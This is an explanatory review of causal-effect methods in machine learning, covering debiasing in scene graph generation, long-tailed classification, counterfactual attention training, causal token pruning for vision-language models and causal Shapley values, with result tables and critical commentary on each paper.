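The table gives results for MOTIFS with SUM fusion, which in this paper is plain addition of the branch scores. Each cell lists mean recall, then ordinary recall, both at 100 guesses. Reweighting makes rare relations count for more in the loss, and resampling makes them appear more often in training.

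| Method | Boxes and labels given | Boxes given | Nothing given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.8 / 67.9 | 8.5 / 39.9 | 6.8 / 36.9 |
| Reweighting | 21.9 / 61.7 | 10.9 / 31.5 | 9.8 / 29.3 |
| Resampling | 20.0 / 66.7 | 11.8 / 38.8 | 9.7 / 35.4 |
| Direct branch alone | 17.6 / 66.9 | 9.2 / 39.5 | 8.1 / 36.7 |
| Total effect (TE) | 29.0 / 51.7 | 14.0 / 35.4 | 9.6 / 23.9 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | 1.4 / 1.3 | 10.6 / 37.4 | 6.0 / 26.8 |
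| TDE | 29.1 / 51.4 | 14.9 / 29.9 | 9.8 / 20.3 |

In the first task, the TDE nearly doubles mean recall, and two other networks improve by similar amounts. Ordinary recall, however, falls by 16.5 points. The researchers attribute this drop to annotators who chose the less specific label "on" where the corrected network predicts "standing on", which is counted as an error. This probably explains part of the drop, but they also concede that the method overuses action words, for example predicting "holding" for a pole and a sign where "on" would be more natural.

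A separate test supports their explanation. They used image captions to search for the matching scene graph among those of 1,000 images, and the median rank of the right image improved from 155 to 91, compared with 124 for resampling. The finer relations therefore contain information about the pictures.

In the third task, which is the closest to practical use, the TDE has no real advantage in mean recall over reweighting or resampling, and its ordinary recall is much lower. The TDE does better on combinations of objects and relation that never occurred in training, recovering 2.9% of them in the third task, against 0.3% for resampling and 0.0% for reweighting. But the direct branch alone recovered 2.7%, so it provides nearly all of that benefit without any subtraction.

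### How much of the bias passes through the labels

With SUM fusion, the label score and the region score appear in both terms of the TDE and cancel, leaving the direct branch's output for the real features minus its output for average features. For the first task in the table, dropping the other branches raises mean recall from 15.8 to 17.6, and then subtracting the average-feature output raises it to 29.1.

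So most of the improvement comes from correcting the direct branch, which is itself biased toward common relations. This fits poorly with the idea that the bias passes through the labels. However, MOTIFS also feeds the labels into its direct branch, so some of that branch's bias may depend on them.

The total effect provides another check. It replaces both the features and the labels with averages in the subtracted term, so the labels' influence stays in the answer. It still reaches a mean recall of 29.0, only 0.1 below the TDE. The researchers acknowledge that the two perform similarly, but say the total effect removes a general bias of the dataset, whereas the TDE removes the bias specific to each pair of objects. The distinction is real, but it matters more for unseen combinations in the second task, where the TDE recovered 4.5% and the total effect 2.0%.

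The labels also don't act as a mediator in the first task, because annotators supply them. The network doesn't infer them from the features, so masking the features can't change them. Since there is no arrow from X to M, the features have no indirect effect to remove. The paper's largest gain comes from this task, the only one without mediation.

### Momentum and rare classes

Liu and colleagues also count work on disentangled representations and on adversarial examples among the methods that put the bias in the mediator. *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (Tang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) extends the idea further, to image classification in general.

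Large image collections are usually long-tailed, with many examples of a few "head" classes and very few examples of each "tail" class. ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed benchmark, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. Networks trained on such data tend to mistake tail classes for head classes.

Tang and colleagues trace this bias to momentum, a standard part of the optimizer. At each step of training, the optimizer updates the parameters using a running sum of gradients rather than the latest gradient alone:

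v_t = μ · v_{t−1} + g_t

Here g_t is the current gradient and μ, which they set to 0.9, controls how slowly old gradients fade. Head classes supply most of the gradients, so the sum leans toward them, and the network learns to produce head-like feature vectors for every image. In their graph, momentum is a confounder, a common cause of the features X and the prediction Y. The mediator D is the part of the feature vector along the "head direction", which they estimate from a running average of feature vectors during training.

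Tang and colleagues' case against momentum in particular is weak. In their illustration, examples of class A have the gradient (1, 1) and examples of class B have (−1, 1). With 50 examples of each, the average is (0, 1), which favors neither class. With 99 of A and 1 of B, it is (0.98, 1), almost the same as A's gradient. But this average would be just as lopsided in an optimizer without momentum. They find that accuracy on tail classes is more sensitive to μ than accuracy on head classes, so momentum may make the bias worse, but the imbalance in the data looks like the root cause.

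Their correction has two parts. During training, they divide each class score by the length of the feature vector and, roughly, by the length of the class's weight vector. They derive this step from a formula for adjusting for confounders. *Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (2020) was reviewed at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One reviewer found parts of the derivation unclear and pointed out that it leads to normalized classifiers, which already worked well on this problem. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a strong contribution after the rebuttal.

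The second part is the subtraction at inference. Write x for the feature vector, d for its component along the head direction, and w_i for the weights of class i. Leaving out some scaling details, the score for class i is

(w_i · x − α · w_i · d) / ((‖w_i‖ + γ) · ‖x‖)

where γ is a small constant and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 this is the TDE. The first term uses the whole feature vector, and the second uses a null input that retains only the head component. Tang and colleagues compare the second term to a placebo, which reveals how much of a cure would have happened without the drug.

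They argue that the TDE preserves the useful side of the head component. A warthog does look like a pig, and the network can use that resemblance and then tell the two apart by the tusks. But setting α = 1 in the formula leaves w_i · (x − d), which no longer contains the head component, so subtracting it is the same as deleting it, as with SUM fusion in scene graphs. They acknowledge in an appendix that the TDE and the NDE should in theory be identical for long-tailed classification. The advantages they give for the TDE are that it needs no second stage of training and can handle networks with nonlinear modules after the feature vector.

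On ImageNet-LT they don't use α = 1 either, but chose α = 3 based on validation results. Since x − 3d equals (x − d) − 2d, the head component has a weight of −2. The classifier therefore goes well beyond removing an effect and penalizes classes for lying along the head direction. Wu and colleagues got their best results by subtracting only a fraction of the suspect part.

The next table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-LT for classes with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20. Decouple-LWS, the best earlier method in their comparison, first trains the whole network on the imbalanced data and then rebalances the classifier.

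| Method | Many images | Medium | Few | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 66.1 | 38.4 | 8.9 | 45.0 |
| Decouple-LWS | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| Normalized training alone | 67.9 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 48.6 |
| Normalized training and subtraction | 62.7 | 48.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |

Normalized training improves accuracy on all three groups. The subtraction then more than doubles accuracy on the rarest classes but lowers it by 5.2 points on the most common ones. This raises overall accuracy on the test set, which is balanced across classes. It might not do so for a designer whose users mostly submit pictures from the most common classes.

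The validation results show the same trade-off. Raising α from 2.5 to 3 left overall accuracy at 53.3, but lowered accuracy on common classes from 66.2 to 64.5 and raised it on rare classes from 29.4 to 32.6. The choice between the two values therefore depends on whether errors on common or rare classes matter more.

The benefit shrinks as the data become more balanced, as one would expect if the method corrects for imbalance. The subtraction raised accuracy from 71.7% to 80.6% on a version of CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset, in which the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. When the ratio was 10, accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.5%.

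### Knowledge of the task decides the path

The long-tail method makes an exception on LVIS, a dataset for finding and outlining objects. The network also has to recognize "background" regions, which contain no object of interest. These make up most of the training samples, so background is a head class too. When Tang and colleagues applied the subtraction to every class, average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 25.7 to 23.4. When they exempted background, it rose to 28.4. They describe background as a "good" head class because most candidate regions are in fact background. The head component is defined the same way for background as for every other class, so the designer has to use knowledge of the task to decide that its effect on background is worth keeping.

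The reason for preferring the direct path in scene graphs is similar. The researchers distinguish content, meaning the visual features of the two objects, from context, meaning their names and surroundings. They treat content as the main cue because a relation can't exist without the objects, and the features show what the objects are doing. They don't claim that direct effects are better in general. Which effect to keep depends on which one the researcher wants to know about. In an appendix, they give the example of smoking, where nicotine is a mediator between cigarettes and cancer, and researchers sometimes care mainly about the nicotine.

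The effect sizes alone could have supported a different choice of which path to treat as bias. In the second scene graph task, ranking relations by only the labels' indirect effect gave a mean recall of 10.6, better than the uncorrected network's 8.5. The same ranking scored 1.4 in the first task. The method subtracts the labels' contribution in both tasks.

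## The view that a feature should be weighted by the effect it has through the network

CF-VQA and the scene graph method remove the contribution of a path that someone has judged to be a shortcut. Another group of methods is based on how much each part of the network changes the prediction. The designer trains the parts with large effects to matter more, or keeps them when computation is scarce, and can drop the parts with little effect.

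### Training attention maps to make a difference

*Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to networks that distinguish very similar things, such as bird species or car models. These networks use attention maps, which assign a weight to every position in the image. With ordinary training, the maps may give high weight to the sky if most photographs of a species have sky behind the bird.

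A standard image network first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, X. A small attention module then computes several maps A₁, A₂, ... from X. For each map, the network multiplies the features by the weights and averages over all positions:

h_i = average over positions of X · A_i

The network takes weighted averages of the features, using attention maps as the weights. It joins these averages into one vector, normalizes the vector's length and passes it to a classifier, which scores each class. The features affect the prediction directly, because the network averages them, and indirectly, because they determine the attention maps, which are the mediator.

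To measure the effect of the maps, Rao and colleagues replace them with maps Ā that the attention module did not produce for this image, and keep X as it was:

effect = average over Ā of [Y(X, A) − Y(X, Ā)]

The training loss is then

L = cross-entropy(effect, correct label) + the usual loss

Cross-entropy converts class scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Write p_k for the probability of class k under the real maps, and q_k for its probability under one replacement. Because the exponential of a difference is a ratio, the new term for that replacement equals

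−log[(p_y / q_y) / Σ (p_k / q_k)]

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over all classes. The term is small when the real maps raise the probability of the correct class by a much larger factor than that of any other class.

Suppose two networks both give the right species a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.13 for each. When the attention maps are replaced, the first network's scores become 2.5 and 1. The effects are the drops in score, 0.5 and 0, and the new term is 0.47. The second network's scores both become 1, so its effects are 2 and 0 and the new term is 0.13. The first network hardly needs its attention maps, which raises its new term but not its ordinary loss.

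Training can lower this term by improving the real maps or by worsening the predictions made from the replacement maps. Rao and colleagues want both, and they expect the second to make the classifier rely less on biased cues.

A simplified case shows when this could work. If the classifier is linear, there is no normalization, and each replacement map gives every position the average weight of the real map, the effect depends on a feature only through its covariance with the attention map across positions. A feature that is equally strong everywhere, such as the blue of a picture filled with water, has zero covariance and so contributes nothing. But if the map falls on a patch of sky in one corner and the sky predicts the label, the effect is large and the loss is low, as they would be for a beak.

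The subtraction happens only in training. Once trained, the network predicts as usual from its real attention maps, with no extra computation. Training needs only one more pass through the attention module and the classifier, because Rao and colleagues draw a single replacement for each image instead of computing the average.

### An indirect effect with an invented reference

The quantity in the new loss has the form of a total indirect effect (TIE), Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x*)), because the image features keep their real value in both terms and only the mediator changes. In a TIE, though, M(x*) is the maps that the network computes for a reference image x*, while most of the replacement maps in the new loss don't come from any image. For example, each weight in the random maps is drawn independently between 0 and 2, which gives a speckled pattern that a trained attention module is unlikely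 to produce.

Rao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement on datasets of birds (CUB), cars and aircraft. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Replacement maps | How they are made | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 89.3 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Random | Independent weights between 0 and 2 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 94.2 |
| Uniform | Average real weight at every position | 90.2 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
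| Reversed | Highest real weight minus each weight | 89.2 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Shuffled | Maps of other images in the batch | 90.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

Only the shuffled maps give a true TIE, because they use another training image as x*. They do best on aircraft but add only 0.3 points on cars, where random maps add 1.5. So an invented reference can work at least as well for training as a real one. But Rao and colleagues overstate the similarity when they describe the random, uniform and shuffled maps as performing about equally.

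The reversed maps don't help at all. Rao and colleagues suggest that they are too easy to beat, so the network learns little from the comparison. This seems right, since a reversed map puts the most weight where the real one puts the least, and the effect is probably large from early in training. But it means a large effect isn't evidence of good attention, because the same map can have a large or small effect depending on what replaces it.

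### Gains on standard tests

The method, called CAL, uses random maps in the main comparisons. On the bird dataset, the gain of 1.3 points means about 75 more correct answers on 5,794 test images. Networks with a single attention map start lower and gain more: 2.3 points on birds, 2.1 on cars and 1.4 on aircraft.

Rao and colleagues also tested re-identification, where a network must find other pictures of the same person or vehicle, often taken by different cameras. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is correct. Mean average precision also takes into account how high the other correct results rank. Each cell gives the score without CAL, then with it.

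| Dataset | Searches for | Rank-1 accuracy | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market1501 | People | 94.0 / 94.5 | 85.9 / 87.0 |
| DukeMTMC-ReID | People | 85.7 / 87.2 | 74.0 / 76.4 |
| MSMT17 | People | 75.3 / 79.5 | 50.5 / 56.2 |
| VeRi-776 | Vehicles | 94.5 / 95.4 | 72.0 / 74.3 |
| VehicleID, largest test | Vehicles | 71.0 / 75.1 | 78.0 / 80.9 |

The improvement appears on every dataset and is largest for people on MSMT17, where pictures of the same person vary most. With a stronger base network, mean average precision on MSMT17 still rose from 59.3 to 64.0. I think this is good evidence that the new loss helps with these tasks.

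Higher accuracy on these standard test sets is weaker evidence that the networks stopped using biased cues. None of the sets deliberately changes the relation between background and label, as VQA-CP v2 does between question and answer, so a network could gain accuracy by making better use of either the bird or the sky.

Rao and colleagues measured where the attention falls by drawing a rectangle around the high-attention region of each bird picture and comparing it with a box that annotators had drawn around the bird. Their method raised the overlap from 54.2% to 67.4%. Three other ways of regularizing the maps (randomly dropping weights, spreading the weights out and normalizing them) reduced both overlap and accuracy.

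So the maps move toward the bird. But the overlap can't show which features inside the box the classifier uses, and a deep network's feature vector at the bird's position usually also contains some information about the surroundings.

### Scoring the pieces of a picture

A designer can also use effects to decide what to discard. A vision-language model cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a visual token, a vector it processes alongside the words. One such model, LLaVA-NeXT, can have 2,880 of these tokens for a single picture. Most of them are redundant, and dropping them saves time and memory.

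Many pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention from the text. In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that attention can follow associations in the training data. Their example is a picture of a red car on a beach with the question "What color is the car?" Cars and beaches often appear together, so an attention score may favor patches of sand, which have nothing to do with the answer.

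In their method, the treatment is the presence of a token, and the reference value is a masked token. The score is the size of the token's total effect:

score(i) = ‖Y(token i present) − Y(token i masked)‖

Y is the vector of the model's output scores, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. Taking the length removes the sign, so a token that pushes the model toward a wrong answer can score as high as one that pushes it toward the right one.

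Computing this exactly would take a separate run for each masked token. Zheng and colleagues instead estimate all the scores from one forward and one backward pass. Let v be the token's vector and g the gradient of the loss with respect to it, which gives the loss's sensitivity to small changes in each component. The estimate is

GradScore(i) = ‖g ⊙ v‖

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors component by component.

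GradScore doesn't quite measure the effect in the definition. When v shrinks to zero, the loss changes by roughly the sum of the products, and products of opposite sign cancel. If a token has two components with products 3 and −3, removing it changes the loss by about 0, but its GradScore is 4.2. The reference values also differ, because Zheng and colleagues describe the masked token as starting from the average visual token, whereas the formula approximates a change to zero.

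They prove a bound on the error, which grows with the curvature of the loss, and argue that the curvature is small because training ends in a flat region. But "flat" here usually describes the loss as a function of the network's parameters. The bound is small only if the loss is flat as a function of the token's own vector, which training doesn't ensure.

The method then subtracts a correction for associations between visual and text tokens. For each pair, the correction is the text token's GradScore multiplied by a regression coefficient estimated from 128 calibration examples.

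### Direct and indirect effects of a token

A visual token also changes the hidden states of other tokens, which are the vectors that the model computes for them at each layer. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat those hidden states as the mediator. The token's natural indirect effect (NIE) is what it contributes by changing those states, and its natural direct effect (NDE) is what it contributes without changing them. They assume that the two add up to the total effect, which isn't true in general.

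The choice between these effects can determine which tokens the model keeps. In an example with made-up numbers, the model has three visual tokens for the red car but room for only two, and the effects add.

| Token | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Wheel | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sand | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The wheel has no red in it, so it contributes little directly, but it helps the model recognize the neighboring patches as parts of a car. Ranking by direct effect discards the wheel, ranking by indirect effect discards the door, which is the only patch that shows the color, and ranking by total effect discards the sand.

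A designer who only wants to explain a prediction can use both effects, as Singla and colleagues do, but one who prunes tokens has to choose between them, because each token is either kept or removed.

CausalPrune's algorithm never computes the NDE and NIE separately. At each pruning layer, it computes

layer score(i) = ‖sensitivity of Y to H_i‖ · ‖change in H_i when token i is masked‖

where H_i is the token's own hidden state at that layer. Under the definitions above, this is the direct path. Yet in deriving the layer score, Zheng and colleagues call H_i the mediator, which makes the same path indirect. The product also gives only the largest first-order effect that a change of this size could have, which occurs when the change points in the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

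The layer score suits the decision the algorithm has to make. If the model discards the wheel before the first layer, it loses everything the wheel would have contributed, so the total effect is the right measure. By layer 16, the wheel has already influenced its neighbors, and their hidden states keep that influence after the wheel is gone. Discarding it then removes only what its own hidden state would still have contributed.

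The final ranking gives a weight of 0.6 to the corrected GradScore and 0.4 to the layer score. If both estimates were exact in the example, with the layer score equal to the direct effect, the door would get 0.66, the wheel 0.58 and the sand 0.42. The algorithm would keep the same two tokens as a ranking by total effect, but if it could keep only one, it would keep the door instead of the wheel. Zheng and colleagues chose the weight by trial and found that the layer score alone did worse.

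In a model with 32 layers, pruning takes place at layers 8, 16 and 24, and each step keeps the same fraction of the remaining tokens. Reducing 576 tokens to 128 leaves about 349 after the first step and 211 after the second.

### Accuracy at each pruning rate

Zheng and colleagues tested five models without further training. The next table gives average scores over ten benchmarks for the LLaVA models and eight for the others. The benchmarks cover general questions about pictures, reading text and charts, and hallucination. The main comparison is with CDPruner, a 2025 method that keeps a varied set of tokens.

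| Model | Tokens kept | Share discarded | No pruning | CausalPrune | CDPruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 of 576 | 77.8% | 63.4 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 of 576 | 88.9% | 63.4 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 of 576 | 94.4% | 63.4 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 128 of 576 | 77.8% | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 64 of 576 | 88.9% | 66.2 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
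| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32 of 576 | 94.4% | 66.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 640 of 2,880 | 77.8% | 65.2 | 65.4 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 320 of 2,880 | 88.9% | 65.2 | 64.7 | 64.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 160 of 2,880 | 94.4% | 65.2 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 512 of 1,296 | 60.5% | 83.2 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 256 of 1,296 | 80.2% | 83.2 | 78.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 128 of 1,296 | 90.1% | 83.2 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
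| InternVL3-8B | 256 of 1,280 | 80.0% | 84.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 128 of 1,280 | 90.0% | 84.2 | 72.1 | 70.8 |

CausalPrune scores higher than CDPruner in every row, and its lead on each model grows as the pruning gets more severe. Most of the gaps are 1 point or less, and the CDPruner scores come from the CDPruner paper, not from a rerun under identical conditions.

The losses vary much more between models than between methods. LLaVA-1.5-7B loses 2.5 points when it keeps 32 of its 576 tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL loses 9.3 points when it keeps 128 of 1,296. Qwen2.5-VL's score on questions about charts falls from 86.1 to 66.8, presumably because reading a chart depends on small details in many places. Qwen2.5-VL keeps an average of 88.9% of its original performance on three video benchmarks when 75% of the tokens are discarded, compared with 87.1% for the best competing method.

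Mediation analysis has little to do with these results. Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 tokens.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GradScore only | 62.0 |
| Without the correction for text associations | 62.5 |
| Without layer-by-layer pruning | 62.8 |
| Without mediation analysis | 63.0 |
| Full method | 63.2 |

Mediation analysis adds 0.2 points to the score, less than either of the other two components. Zheng and colleagues write that it raises the score to 63.0, but 63.0 is the score of the version without it.

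### The cost of the scores

For LLaVA-NeXT with 320 tokens, Zheng and colleagues report that computation falls from 41.7 to 3.8 trillion operations and input processing time falls from 246 to 46.8 milliseconds, including 14.8 milliseconds for scoring. CDPruner is slightly faster overall, at 45.4 milliseconds. On POPE, a test of whether a model claims to see absent objects, CausalPrune gets an F1 score of 87.8, compared with 87.2 for CDPruner and 86.8 without pruning.

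These figures seem inconsistent with the algorithm, which starts with a complete forward pass over every token, followed by a backward pass. The forward pass alone takes 246 milliseconds by the paper's measurement, so scoring can't take 14.8 milliseconds unless that figure excludes most of the work. If pruning begins at layer 8 of 32, about a quarter of the layers still process all 2,880 tokens, which would take roughly 10 trillion operations.

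Zheng and colleagues also compress the layers that connect the image encoder to the language model in LLaVA-NeXT. This compression, rather than which tokens the scores select, may explain why the pruned run takes 32 milliseconds with their method and 38 with CDPruner, although both keep 320 tokens.

### Checking the scores themselves

High benchmark accuracy after pruning shows that the retained tokens are enough to answer most questions, but not that the scores measure causal effects correctly. Neighboring patches often contain the same information, so many different selections would work. CDPruner, which isn't meant to measure causal effects, comes within a point in most of the comparisons.

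In one test aimed more directly at spurious cues, Zheng and colleagues group inputs by the strength of "spurious correlation" and find that CausalPrune's lead over FastV, an attention-based method, grows from about 0.2% to more than 3% as the correlation gets stronger. But they measure this strength by the average similarity between visual and text tokens, which could also be high because the picture contains exactly what the question asks about. They describe the measure as cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, yet report strengths above 4, so they must apply some further step that they don't explain.

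A more direct check would mask each token in turn and compare the resulting change in the output with the estimated score. For LLaVA-1.5 this takes 576 extra runs per picture, too many for everyday use but manageable for a few hundred pictures. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

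## The view that both effects belong in a feature's score

Some researchers argue that a feature's score should include both its direct effect and its effect through other features in the feature graph. If a network predicts income from education and job role, for example, they would give education some of the credit for the effect of the job it led to.

### Shapley values and the split

Most of these scores build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In machine learning, the members are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If the feature values start out unknown and are revealed one at a time, a feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. This change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average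 contribution over all orders.

Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With two features, the score of the first is

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

and the score of the second follows by swapping the numbers. The scores always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Computing v(S) requires filling in the unknown features. Marginal Shapley values draw them from their ordinary distribution, whatever values the known features have. Conditional Shapley values draw them from cases in which the known features happen to have the same values. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing them from the distribution that would result if someone intervened in the world to set the known features to those values.

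This third option makes it possible to separate direct and indirect effects. Take one order, and suppose that the features in S are already known when feature i has its turn. Let R stand for the features that come after i, and let do(...) mark an intervention. There are three expected predictions to compare:

A = E[f(x_S, X_i, R) | do(x_S)]

B = E[f(x_S, x_i, R) | do(x_S)]

C = E[f(x_S, x_i, R) | do(x_S, x_i)]

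In A, feature i is still unknown. In B, the network receives the feature's actual value x_i, but the later features keep their distribution from A. In C, the later features also respond to x_i. Feature i contributes C − A in total, of which B − A is the direct effect and C − B the indirect effect. Averaging each effect over all orders gives the direct and indirect parts of the score. These parts have the form of a natural direct effect (NDE) and a total indirect effect (TIE), except that the reference value is a random draw from the data instead of a fixed x*.

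With marginal Shapley values, the later features have the same distribution in B and C. The indirect effect is therefore zero for every feature of every network, and the score contains only direct effects.

Suppose X₁ is the season and X₂ the temperature, both on scales with an average of 0. The season affects the temperature with a coefficient of 0.8, so setting X₁ to 1 raises the expected temperature to 0.8. A network predicts bike rentals as f = x₂, which doesn't depend directly on the season. On a day when x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide between the two features.

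| Order | Season, direct | Season, indirect | Temperature, direct | Temperature, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Temperature first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the season comes first, it accounts for 0.8 of the temperature, and the temperature gets credit only for the remaining 0.2. If the temperature comes first, it gets all the credit, because adding the season then changes nothing. The causal scores are the averages, 0.4 for the season and 0.6 for the temperature. The marginal scores are 0 and 1, because knowing the season never changes the temperatures that the calculation fills in.

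### Credit for a feature the network ignores

The obvious objection is that the season receives 40% of the credit even though the network in this example never uses it. An engineer could feed the network any value of X₁ and get the same prediction.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favor marginal scores in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020). In Heskes and colleagues' account of their argument, the goal is to explain the prediction algorithm, whose inputs are formally distinct from the features in the world. For example, entering a different season into the network doesn't change the temperature input. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others at their ordinary distribution, and the interventional score reduces to the marginal one.

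Heskes and colleagues reply that their score measures the effect of intervening in the world, where changing the season also changes the temperature and, through it, the prediction. They point out that marginal scores leave out root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers, although people normally count these as causes. As in the example of the loan applicants, the two sides use different graphs, with the marginal scores based on the computation graph and the causal scores on the feature graph.

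Heskes and colleagues illustrate their case with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They trained XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict daily rentals from the date, season and weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for early October and high for December. The marginal scores give nearly the same explanation for both days, mostly temperature. The causal scores credit both season and temperature, and their explanations differ between the two days. Nobody knows the correct attribution for either day, so the example can't test which scores are right. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to determine whether practitioners prefer causal explanations.

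I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the score is simply wrong, with one qualification: a feature's causal Shapley value is an average over several interventions, some of which happen after other features are already fixed, so it can differ from the effect of intervening on that feature alone. In the two-feature example, setting the season to 1 raises the expected prediction by 0.8 and setting the temperature to 1 raises it by 1, but their causal scores are 0.4 and 0.6. No set of Shapley scores could match both effects, because the effects add up to 1.8 and the scores have to add up to 1.

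The right score also depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone deciding which inputs to delete from the network needs the marginal score, since deleting the season would change no prediction. Someone asking why predicted rentals fall in winter would learn little if told only that it was cold. A direct effect of zero doesn't make the season a spurious cue, because the season affects the temperature.

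### How the graph changes the scores

Conditional Shapley values also give the season 0.4 here, but they would do so even if the season had no effect on the temperature, because they depend only on the association between the two features. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could produce the same association. The table applies their formulas to the example. Each cell gives the score of X₁, then that of X₂.

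| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0 / 1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0 / 1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 / 1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Each affects the other | 0 / 1 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |

The network and the data are the same in every row. Only the causal scores change with the direction of influence, so their accuracy depends on the causal graph used to compute them.

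The method of Heskes and colleagues does not need a full causal model, which is rarely available. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. In the bike example, the date comes first, then the season, then the weather. For each group with several features, the user also states whether the features are associated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. The method estimates the missing values from a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the training data. If the user puts all features in one group and attributes their association to a hidden common cause, the causal scores equal the marginal ones. Marginal scores can therefore be read as causal scores that assume no feature affects another.

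The last column of the table comes from a variant that combines causal Shapley values with asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019. Asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so the season always comes first and gets the full 0.8. Heskes and colleagues think this variant may suit a clear sequence of events in time, because people tend to blame the root cause of such a sequence.

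A drawback of asymmetric scores is that a causal arrow with zero strength can change them. Their example is a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5, and each input gets a score of 0.25 when the output is 1. If the user then declares that X₁ precedes X₂ with a causal strength of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, because knowing X₁ alone doesn't change the expected output. The symmetric causal scores stay at 0.25 each, which makes them safer when the user is unsure of the order.

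### Building the feature graph into the network

Causal Shapley values combine the feature graph with an already trained network. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, build the graph into the network itself. They argue that an ordinary network has no connections among its input neurons, so no input can affect the output through another input. Their design adds a connection wherever the feature graph has an arrow, and the network learns the parameters of these connections along with the rest.

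Let Z be the other input features that X affects directly. With Z as the mediator, Reddy and colleagues' "average direct causal effect" is the average NDE, and their "average indirect causal effect" is the average natural indirect effect (NIE). The split in causal Shapley values uses the TIE instead of the NIE. Reddy and colleagues write that their direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but this is true only when X and Z don't interact.

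Training alternates between two phases in every pass through the data. In the first phase, the connections among the inputs stay frozen, and the rest of the network learns from the real feature values. In the second, the network receives real values only for features without causes in the graph. It computes every other feature from its causes, using the new connections, and passes the results on to the later layers. All the parameters then change to reduce

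loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (x_i − predicted x_i)²

where λ sets the importance of reconstructing the features accurately. To measure an indirect effect afterward, one changes X, lets the new connections update Z, and gives the later layers the updated Z along with the reference value of X. The method assumes that the graph has no unobserved common causes.

Reddy and colleagues' main example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education and job role, education affects job role, and all three affect income. They think that, for fairness, status should have no direct effect on the prediction, though it may have an indirect effect through education and job role. An ordinary network can represent only the direct effect, which is the one they want to rule out. With their network, an auditor can measure both effects and see whether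 the direct one is close to zero. But nothing in the training loss pushes the direct effect toward zero, so the design can reveal an unfair direct effect without removing it.

They compared five methods by the root mean squared error (RMSE) between each method's scores and the total causal effects. Integrated gradients is a gradient-based score, Causal Attributions estimates average effects assuming the inputs are independent, and CREDO trains a network to match prior knowledge about its effects.

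| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Causal Attributions | Causal Shapley | CREDO | Reddy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
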